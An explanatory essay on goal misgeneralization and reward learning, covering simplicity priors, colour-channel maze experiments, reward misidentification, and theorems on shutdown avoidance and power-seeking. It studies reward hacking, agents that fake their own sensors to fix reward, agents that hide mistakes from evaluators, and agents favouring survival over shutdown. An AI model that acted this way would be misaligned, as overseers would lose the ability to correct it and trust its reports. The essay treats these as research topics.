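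Suppose language A has 10-bit words for "coin" and "end", and needs another 40 bits to express "if familiar, otherwise". Coin then takes 10 bits and coind takes 60. Language B has 10-bit words for "coind" and "encoin", so coind takes 10 bits and coin takes 60. These lengths satisfy the theorem with $c = 50$. But a learner that chooses the shortest consistent goal will choose coin if it uses A and coind if it uses B. Many theoretical learners instead give each goal a prior weight of $2^{-K}$. With A, such a learner initially favours coin by $2^{50}$ (about a quadrillion) to 1. With B, it favours coind by the same margin.

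More data will overcome the constant only if the goals disagree on some of it. Suppose the learner may keep a goal that gets some levels wrong, but must use 5 bits to record each exception. The designers now add $n$ unfamiliar levels in which the coin is not at the end, and reward the agent for reaching the coin. In language B, coin still takes 60 bits, while coind takes $10 + 5n$. Coind is shorter with up to nine of these levels, ties with coin at ten, and is longer with eleven or more. Familiar levels add nothing to the length of either goal, so adding 100,000 of them instead would leave the gap at 50 bits.

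There is a good reason to trust short hypotheses, and it applies in any language chosen before the data arrive. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ goals have descriptions of at most $k$ bits. A goal that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of levels has a chance below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of fitting $m$ training levels drawn at random. The chance that any such goal of at most $k$ bits fits them all is therefore below

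$$2^{k+1}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For goals of up to 60 bits that are wrong on more than 1% of levels, 6,000 training levels bring this figure below one in ten million. But the guarantee only covers levels from the same source as the training levels. Coin, coind and "end of level" make no mistakes on those levels, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer any of them. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, similarly defend algorithms that favour short hypotheses only as a pragmatic basis for learning, not as a justification of Occam's razor, the general preference for simpler hypotheses.

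### Quine's natural kinds

If the world itself favoured one vocabulary, simplicity could be measured in that one. W. V. Quine took roughly this view in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He argued that green emeralds form a kind and grue emeralds do not, because two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones of which only one is green. He thought people can generalize successfully because they are born with a sense of similarity that fits the world fairly well. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he called this fit "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". He added that people revise their kinds as they mature, and that science eventually replaces them with kinds further removed from immediate impressions.

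The evolutionary explanation assumes that what has worked so far will keep working. Stemmer (1978), in *A Partial Solution to the Goodman Paradox*, points out, following Goodman, that grue things have so far played the same role in evolution as green things, so natural selection cannot have favoured ancestors who expected green over those who expected grue. Past experience does count against a version of grue with a switch date of 1900, just as a training level with the coin moved would count against "end of level". To justify predictions about the future, Stemmer has to add a postulate that nature will continue to be uniform in the way people intuitively expect. He also describes a spatial version of grue, meaning green on Earth and blue everywhere else. This version is the closest parallel to goal misgeneralization, with the training levels corresponding to Earth.

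Quine's reply also assumes a learner that sorts things as people do. He did not think that the kinds people recognise were special in general. *Simple Colours* (2009) quotes his remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". The maze agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line also went by colour. But its sense of similarity came from its architecture and training, so human evolution gives no reason to expect it to match ours. It might still match if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, which claims that a wide range of learners in the same world come to use roughly the same high-level concepts.

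### Pairs of a goal and a way of choosing

The ambiguity grows if the learner also has to work out how a goal leads to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that tries to infer a person's reward from her behaviour. People make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer both a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A pair fits if $p(R)$ equals the person's actual policy $\pi$. The system already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so more observation cannot help.

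Every possible reward fits the person's policy $\pi$, because one can combine it with a planner that returns $\pi$ regardless of the reward. Whatever policy the system then follows on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

Simplicity might be expected to exclude the sillier pairs. Suppose Ann plays CoinRun, heads for the coin and keeps misjudging one kind of jump. Write $\dot p$ and $\dot R$ for the planner and reward that most people would ascribe to her. At least four other pairs predict exactly the same moves:

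| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\dot p, \dot R)$ | Pursues reward but misjudges some jumps | Reaching the coin | She wants the coin and makes mistakes |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does, bad jumps included |
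| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | She always does what she least wants |
| $(-\dot p, -\dot R)$ | Reverses the reward, then plans as $\dot p$ does | The negative of $\dot R$ | She wants to avoid the coin but acts as if she wanted it |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the pairs built from $\pi$, in the middle three rows, are close to the shortest possible. Take any pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into any of these three. If the instructions add at most $c$ bits, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

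$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p, R) + c$$

and the same holds for $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The pair in the last row needs only two minus signs more than the reasonable pair, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes Ann's reward from its exact opposite. All this depends on the language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. In a language that encodes the reasonable pair as "0" and gives every other pair a very long description, the reasonable pair wins easily. They therefore limit the result to languages in which the extra instructions are short.

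They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable planner has to contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational. This evidence is much weaker than the proof, because Ann's behaviour, $\pi$, is complicated too. The shortest program for $\pi$ might work by computing $\dot p(\dot R)$, in which case the degenerate pairs would contain the reasonable pair. The reasonable pair would then be shorter, but only by a few instructions, and a different language could easily reverse that.

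Counting running time as well as length does not help much, because a planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as $\pi$ itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not other pairs that divide the complexity more evenly.

Any of the pairs will do for predicting Ann's moves. The choice matters for a system designed to help her, because it could determine whether the system brings her the coin or keeps it away from her. Armstrong's follow-up, *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, makes the same distinction. It argues that people ascribe preferences in this sense to find out what to satisfy, not to improve their predictions.

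### Assumptions about the planner

To separate the pairs, the system needs beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and the system cannot get them from observation alone. If it assumes that Ann is perfectly rational, it excludes the pairs with reversed planners. But it also excludes the reasonable pair, since she makes mistakes, and it leaves $R_\pi$, for which her behaviour is optimal. If it assumes that she is noisily rational, it allows for mistakes, but if she repeats the same one, it may infer that she wanted the result.

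Other approaches assume more about human error. Owain Evans and colleagues specified particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with a person's preferences. Later work starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this promising and hope that, with a few minimal assumptions, data can determine the rest.

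Another way to infer what a person wants is to look at how she reaches her decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this only works if the variables labelled "cards" and "behaviour" really represent those things, so whoever reads the code must already know how to interpret Alice's representation.

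A representation therefore determines both which goals are consistent with the training and how much weight each one receives. In the game with eight situations, recording parity instead of position leaves the same goals open, but it makes "an odd number of yeses" a single word and "at the end" a compound of three words.

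## Goals defined over raw observations

A network that plays from images receives its input as numbers, and a goal that is simple to define in those numbers may have no name in English. In the maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. The candidate goals were "yellow thing" and "line", but the image has no single number for yellow. Each pixel has three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue.

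### The colour-channel experiment

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether such agents really prefer colour to shape. They first found that the software in the original test shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it. In the largest mazes, this made the red line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When either object remained, it took up only one to four pixels, which is barely enough to show the shape of a line.

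They therefore built a simpler maze with a fixed five-by-five grid, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours, with each colour channel either fully on or fully off. Training an agent now took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels containing two objects.

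A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, while an agent moving at random took about 96, so the researchers could tell an unusual preference from incompetence. Agents accidentally stepped on the object they weren't pursuing about 20% of the time, so picking one object 80% of the time counted as a full preference for it.

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers made the line green, still the right shape and the wrong colour, many agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate well.

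The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose is that agents find the yellow line through one colour channel. The line is bright in both red and green, so either channel is enough in training. On a black background, four simple goals that fit the training make these predictions:

| What the agent seeks | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
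| Yellow things | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| Lines | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| Things bright in the red channel | No preference | Gem | Red line |
| Things bright in the green channel | Gem | No preference | Green line |

The original test, shown in the first column of predictions, cannot distinguish an agent that seeks yellow from one that uses the green channel. Goals can also combine a channel with a shape. An agent that looks for lines in the green channel would take the gem over a red line, because the red line doesn't appear in that channel, but would take a green line over the gem. An agent that seeks only yellow or only lines would not make both choices.

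A choice between a red line and a green line does separate the channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and found a roughly even split between the two lines. Many agents had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. An agent's preference for green over red also predicted its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel, which retraining with another seed could change.

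The backgrounds seem to have influenced that choice. The original textures contain more of some colours than others, which makes an object easier to pick out in some channels. With these textures, the red and green lines gave quite different results against the gem. With black backgrounds the results were much more alike, and with grey ones the difference disappeared, although more agents lost competence.

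The human list of candidate goals, "yellow thing" and "line", thus left out the goals that many of the agents had. A designer using that list who saw an agent take the gem in the original test would have concluded that it wanted yellow things. She would then have expected it to take the gem over a green line too, and would have been wrong about many of the agents.

The channel does not fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so shape probably mattered to it as well. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization, but when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, which the researchers cannot explain.

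They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. A few agents behaved unlike nearly all the rest. Only one agent was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were bright in only one channel, but readily sought purple lines. A designer who trains a single agent cannot tell from its training score whether it is one of these.

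Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their mazes may be too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful generalization, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape. Real images also rarely contain pure single-channel colours. An explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold if the network is retrained with a different seed.

Brown and Young later found the opposite preference in their mazes, where shape guided agents more than colour did. A cross was the most influential feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least. They attribute the importance of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used a convolutional network, so that tendency cannot be the full explanation. Brown and Young also found that training on one feature could raise or lower the value an agent placed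 on another, and that features rewarded in a first stage of training kept some of their value after a second stage that did not reward them. They trained each agent with only one seed, so their results cannot show how much the outcome of a single training procedure varies.

### Worlds that look the same

Goals over observations also cannot express what the designers intend when two situations they value differently produce the same observation. Finer colours or sharper images would not remove this limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which made a garden of watered tomatoes look identical to a garden of dry ones.

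Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with an imaginary device called a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d$, which turns the world's real output $o^e$ into what the agent observes, $o = d(o^e)$. At first $d$ changes nothing. They asked which of four idealized agents would use the box to deceive themselves.

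An agent that maximizes a reward signal between 0 and 1 would use it to set the signal permanently to 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

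$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the learner expects to earn half the maximum reward honestly, it uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. Since it can become nearly certain by exploring, it eventually uses the box unless it is already earning a perfect score.

Two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined by a sequence of observations, and it programs the box to show that sequence if this is quicker than achieving the goal in the world. The other tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Both have to replace their observations and so can no longer see the world, whereas the reward-maximizing agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations unchanged. The fourth agent wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, and it would not consistently use the box because fake observations contain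 no information about the world. Ring and Orseau present arguments for these results, not complete proofs.

In training without a usable box, "receive reward" and "do what earns reward" fit the data equally well. If the learner can express only goals defined over observations, the goals consistent with its training include "receive reward" but not "do what earns reward".

Memory of past observations does not help, since the box can fake a whole sequence of them. But the agent's own actions can help. An agent that remembers switching on the box can tell a fake picture from a real one. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses this fact. His agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the history by what the model implies about the world:

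$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden variables, $P(z \mid h,q)$ is the probability of $z$ given what the agent has done and seen, and $u_q$ is the score $z$ would receive.

Hibbard illustrates the idea with two small worlds. In the first, a switch keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random new one. The agent sees the switch directly, can override its own sensor, and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next value. With the sensor unaltered, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. In the second world, the agent has to guess a variable that it never sees but can infer from two that it does. It again does better with unaltered sensors,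 because the world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern at every step.

In both worlds, the agent needs undistorted observations to make good guesses. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations, so its goal would give it no reason to protect its sensors. He also stresses that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents.

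*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar distinction in a more general setting. Wireheading, named after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through a wire, means seizing control of one's reward. An agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world and not on how its sensors distort that state. But if its utility is the reward signal, the best states are those in which a delusion fixes the signal at 1. An agent that is still learning which utility function it should have could also tamper with the evidence to make an easily satisfied function look correct.

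Hibbard's method shifts the difficulty to specifying the goal before the agent has learned its model. The designers write a description, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches. In his example with the unseen variable, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable matches. Hibbard acknowledges that a description could match nothing in the model, or several things. He thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to avoid this, but his examples do not test that, because the agent in them learns the same variables the designer had in mind.

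*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies human evaluators who, like the agents they judge, can see only part of what happens. In one example, even if the learning method correctly models what the evaluators can see, their judgments still fit a reward that greatly overvalues success reached while hiding output. An agent trained on that reward would have an incentive to hide its mistakes. In another example, a correct model of what the evaluators can see removes all ambiguity about the reward.

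### When unseen states can have any value

Self-deception can also lead to self-preservation. Ring and Orseau consider a world that can rewrite the agent's program. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can lose that reward only if something changes its program, so under their simplifying assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Their argument starts from one particular goal, while Krakovna and Kramar reach a similar conclusion by counting all the goals that fit the training.

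The theorem concerns a trained agent in a new state where one action shuts it down permanently. Its other actions lead to states it never visited in training, including some it can return to repeatedly, which we will call rooms. Assume that no reward is negative. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect a room's reward on every visit. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits to a room, with later visits discounted at rate γ. The theorem covers rooms for which $V$ is greater than 1.

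Whether a distant room qualifies depends on γ. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the room and can then stay, $V = \gamma^9/(1-\gamma)$. This is about 0.67 when γ is 0.8, so the room does not qualify, and about 3.9 when γ is 0.9, so it does.

Now take any goal in the consistent set that favours shutdown. Shutdown must be worth more than going to the room and staying there, so

$$r(\text{off}) > V\,r(\text{room}) \ge r(\text{room})$$

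Swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth $r(\text{room})$, while the room is worth $V\,r(\text{off})$, which is larger. The swapped goal favours avoiding shutdown. With $n$ such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown gives rise to $n$ goals that favour avoiding it. No goal turns up twice, because after each swap the highest reward is in a different room. Goals that avoid shutdown therefore outnumber the others by at least $n$ to 1, and their share is at least

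$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

There are infinitely many goals, so the share is measured within each group of goals that assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose there are three rooms and a shutdown state, and only one of the four has a reward. Shutdown is best in one of the four possible arrangements, so the share of goals that avoid it is 3/4. With 100 rooms, the share is 100/101.

The proof works only if every swap produces another goal in the consistent set. Krakovna and Kramar argue that it does, because the rewards of unseen states do not affect the rewards received in training. This holds only if the agent could not have reached the unseen states from the training states, as in CoinRun, and the hypothesis class contains every rearrangement of the rewards.

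Goals over a code generally fail that second condition. Suppose the code records only whether the agent is touching a coin, and training has established that coins are good. If neither the rooms nor the shutdown state contains a coin, they all have the same code and the same value. Swapping their rewards changes nothing, and the agent has no reason to avoid shutdown. If one room has a coin, the only goal consistent with training favours that room. Now suppose the code records only whether the agent is doing what its operator asked, and training rewarded this. If the operator asks it to shut down, every goal consistent with training favours shutdown, because the shutdown state, though new, has a code that training already rewarded.

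The theorem fits raw observations best, because each unseen state can have its own image and each image can have its own value. But training a real network does not set the value of each image independently. The maze agents generalised to new objects through colour channels, so the values they assigned to new images depended on one another.

### Counting goals over features

Krakovna and Kramar build on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which show that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open. Turner has also examined rewards that must depend on features of a state. In one small grid, the agent can go left and settle in one of two states, or go right and settle in one of three. If every state can have its own reward, the theorems guarantee that at least half of the reward assignments favour going right. A stronger version that Turner conjectured would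 guarantee only 3/5.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The left side has a triangle, and the right side has a circle and a star. If the three shapes have different positive values, the most valuable shape is on the right in two out of three arrangements of these values. The guaranteed share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the class of goals is smaller.

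Other features lower the share. If the code has only one feature for being alive and one for being dead, the two can swap values, so surviving and dying are favoured equally often, whereas over raw states the ratio could be 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival. Features can also remove the guarantee. In another of Turner's grids, the features are the agent's coordinates, and the agent can go left to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), or right to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). It goes right if both coordinates have positive weight and left if both have negative weight, and swapping the weights changes neither decision.

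The signs of the weights matter in larger games too. Suppose an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II tries to maximize a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent has a reason to stay alive and gather that resource. If all are negative, it gets rid of its resources and then has no reason to avoid losing. A commenter objected that an agent with a huge stock to get rid of might first need to defeat its opponent. Turner agreed that the answer depends on the game.

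The tendency disappears when goals can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, left or right, three times. If it presses left first, its screen goes black permanently. If it presses right first, the screen stays on, and each later press shows one of two pictures, depending on the button. Assume exactly one possible outcome has the highest value, and each outcome is equally likely to be that one.

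| What a goal can depend on | Outcomes with the screen off | Outcomes with the screen on | Share favouring "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The sequence of screens and presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

Once the screen is off, the remaining presses do nothing, but they still produce different histories. A goal that can depend on presses can therefore rank any one of four histories that end with the screen off highest. Making the representation finer raises the share from 2/3 to 4/5 and then lowers it to 1/2, so the share does not always grow with the number of goals the learner can express.

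Recording actions does not guarantee that an agent is safe, because the larger class still contains every goal that ignores actions, and those goals favour keeping the screen on as often as before. The 1/2 is an average over the whole class, and training could easily favour the goals that ignore actions. Hibbard's agent needs its record of actions for a different reason, which is to detect false sensor readings.

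### Objections to the counts

An example from Thorstad shows how much depends on what counts as one state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is right, and designers can neutralize the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathizes with the second answer. But an agent that groups states in this way has restricted its goals to a code, so a count of reward functions over separate states no longer describes it.

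Thorstad also questions what the count implies about a real agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and assigns these outcomes values of 1 and −100. A person with the two values swapped would rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make him more likely to commit one. Likewise, an agent that favours shutdown might have had little chance of ending up with rearranged values, if its training was reasonably good and it could learn from it.

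Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection by counting only goals that fit the training. But to turn a share of those goals into a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to pick any of them. The maze agents are evidence against that assumption. Their behaviour all fitted training on the yellow line, yet with textured backgrounds most of them preferred the gem to a red line, and changing the backgrounds changed the distribution of preferences. This makes $n/(n+1)$ less credible as a forecast. Uneven selection could make avoiding shutdown either more or less likely, so the result does not show that real training favours shutdown.

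Thorstad points out that even if the forecast were right, avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity, the outcome that arguments for catastrophic risk depend on. Power in these theorems means the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to save whales. He also cites Dmitri Gallow, who finds that highly capable agents may favour keeping options open but argues that disempowering people could close some off by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

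Turner has since become a critic too. He still considers his analysis of features technically correct, but thinks it is practically irrelevant to alignment because it treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In his view, rewards in training mostly determine how the network's parameters change, and the resulting agent need not pursue reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the theorems, accepts that they hold only under their assumptions about symmetry or training. It leaves open whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

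In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest claim. The earlier theorems assume that agents maximize a discounted sum of rewards, or that they face a particular kind of environment. Tarsney drops these assumptions and considers an agent with any utility function over a finite list of final outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he assumes that an assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any reordering of it. He proves that power, in several senses, is useful for most such goals. But he also proves that one cannot rank all of an agent's options by how much power they give, so in many situations predicting its choice requires some knowledge of its goals. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

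Tarsney's proof still needs a list of outcomes to permute. If one of them is "the agent is off", splitting it into a thousand outcomes that differ only in the last number the agent computed changes what the assumption of ignorance implies about the same agent.

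## Goals defined over learned features

A neural network has to learn its features from the same data that are supposed to teach it the goal. A network that scores situations usually has the form

$$g(x) = h_w(\varphi_\theta(x))$$

where $\varphi_\theta$ turns an observation into a code, $h_w$ scores the code, and training adjusts the numbers θ and w together. The learner in the game with coins had its code from the start, so training only had to settle which codes were good.

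The consistent set for a network that learns its own features is the union of the consistent sets for all the codes it could learn. A coarse code rules out many objectives, but only once the network has settled on that code. Suppose a learner in the coin game can record only one of coin, colour or position. After seeing 111 labelled good and 000 labelled bad, it has exactly one consistent goal under each choice. The data favour none of these choices, so "coin", "yellow" and "at the end" all remain possible. Similarly, in the colour-channel experiment, either channel was enough for the maze agents in training, and the random seed influenced which one an agent used.

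### The person has features too

When a robot learns from people, the person's judgements also depend on a representation. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the person's representation and the robot's interact. The person reduces her sensory observations $o_H$ to the aspects that matter for the task, $\varphi_H(o_H)$, and judges by a reward over those aspects. The robot encodes its own sensor observations $o_R$ as $\varphi_R(o_R)$ and looks for a reward over this encoding that explains her judgements. If the encoding leaves out a feature she cares about, the robot misinterprets her, as happened with the robot arm that could not represent its distance from the person pushing it away.

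They score how well the two representations match with

$$\psi(\varphi_R,\varphi_H) = -\min_F \sum \lVert F^{\top}\varphi_R(o_R) - \varphi_H(o_H)\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over everything the two could observe together, F is a matrix, $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is the number of features in the robot's code, and λ sets the penalty for each feature. The first term is zero if each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the robot's. The robot can then express any reward that is a weighted sum of her features, because

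$$w \cdot \varphi_H(o_H) = w \cdot F^{\top}\varphi_R(o_R) = (Fw)\cdot\varphi_R(o_R)$$

The second term favours small codes, which can contain fewer accidental correlations. The score therefore favours a code that can express the intended goal and little else.

Nobody can observe $\varphi_H$ directly, so people have to supply information about it. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a better match always takes human effort, whether people provide more training data, list features or design tasks from which a network can learn them. Even a perfect match would not determine the goal if two of the person's features always vary together in training.

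### Three ways for a learned reward to fail

An experiment from 2022 shows how a learned reward can go wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label which of two recorded attempts was better. A small network then learned a reward r from up to 52,326 such comparisons, assuming that

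$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where r(A) is the total reward of attempt A. Finally, they trained a robot to maximize the learned reward and checked how often it succeeded at the real task.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
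| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward did, so the failures were not due to a lack of skill.

In the feeding task, the network had every feature it needed to express the intended goal, including the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but the data also fitted a proxy. Most recorded attempts approached from the front, where a spoon moving towards the mouth is also moving towards the back of the head. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance, so the robot could raise its score by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

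In another test, Tien and colleagues removed the food from the inputs of the network that learned the reward. This network could not represent the intended goal, because the preferences depended on where the food went. It put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and also on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that were unrelated to the true reward. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. When the network could observe all the relevant features, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The missing feature therefore prevented the network from learning the goal, even though a robot could do the task without it.

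Training on the itch-scratching task failed for another reason. A successful scratch has to touch the target, stay below a maximum force, and land far enough from the previous point of contact. The intended reward could be computed from the network's inputs, but the network did not learn it even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant features. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single intermediate feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

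Accuracy on new comparisons predicted these failures poorly. With noisy preferences, some rewards that were 99.5% accurate on validation data led to worse behaviour than others that were 98.5% accurate. The networks had only two small hidden layers, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often current systems would fail.

### When the person's picture is the simpler one

A machine can also misread a person because it represents something that she does not. For example, a person may stand in a bike lane without noticing that it is one. A machine that assumes she has noticed could infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use the term *construal* for the simplified picture of the world that a person uses to plan.

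Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person plans with the true dynamics T, meaning the true rules for what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues infer her reward R together with the dynamics $\tilde T$ that she has in mind:

$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

where ζ is her observed path. They tested this in small grid mazes, which they explain with a story about a city. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Some buildings are unlocked, so she could walk through them, but she thinks that all of them are locked. In one of three mazes she can reach the bakery anyway, and she goes there. In the other two she can't reach it without going through a building, so she goes to the restaurant.

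Alice went to the restaurant more often, so the method that inferred only a reward wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that she prefers it. The joint method correctly inferred that she prefers the bakery. Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to make the same inferences, and their answers were much closer to the joint method's.

The joint method depended on the one maze where Alice could reach the bakery by a route she knew. Without that maze, her behaviour would fit both "prefers the bakery but thinks the buildings are locked" and "prefers the restaurant". The researchers had also decided in advance that the possible difference between people was whether they noticed the unlocked buildings. A machine that had to discover this would face the larger problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which any reward can fit the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

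Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The last factor is the largest disagreement between the two sets of dynamics, measured from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90 times this disagreement. But two policies can't differ in value by more than 20 under these settings, so the bound is uninformative once the disagreement exceeds about 0.22. When a person mistakes a door for a wall, the disagreement is 2. The maze experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the bound is that ignoring construals does harm.

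Another approach changes the robot's features before inferring any reward. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, started with a vision network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted its last layer to fit a simulated person's rankings of 150 sets of three videos. The robot then earned reward for matching a preferred demonstration in the adjusted features. In a toy task of pushing an object without entering a forbidden area, it did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. A network that learned a reward directly from the same rankings gave high scores to some behaviour the simulated person disliked.

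### Many sets of features fit the same data

Even unlimited observations may not determine which features a network learns. Suppose a camera films objects whose size s and brightness b vary independently. Measure each from its average, and suppose each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with variance 1. A network could encode an object as s and b, but it could also use

$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt2}$$

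These two features also vary independently, follow the same bell curve, and determine the image just as well, so no number of unlabelled images can provide evidence for one pair over the other.

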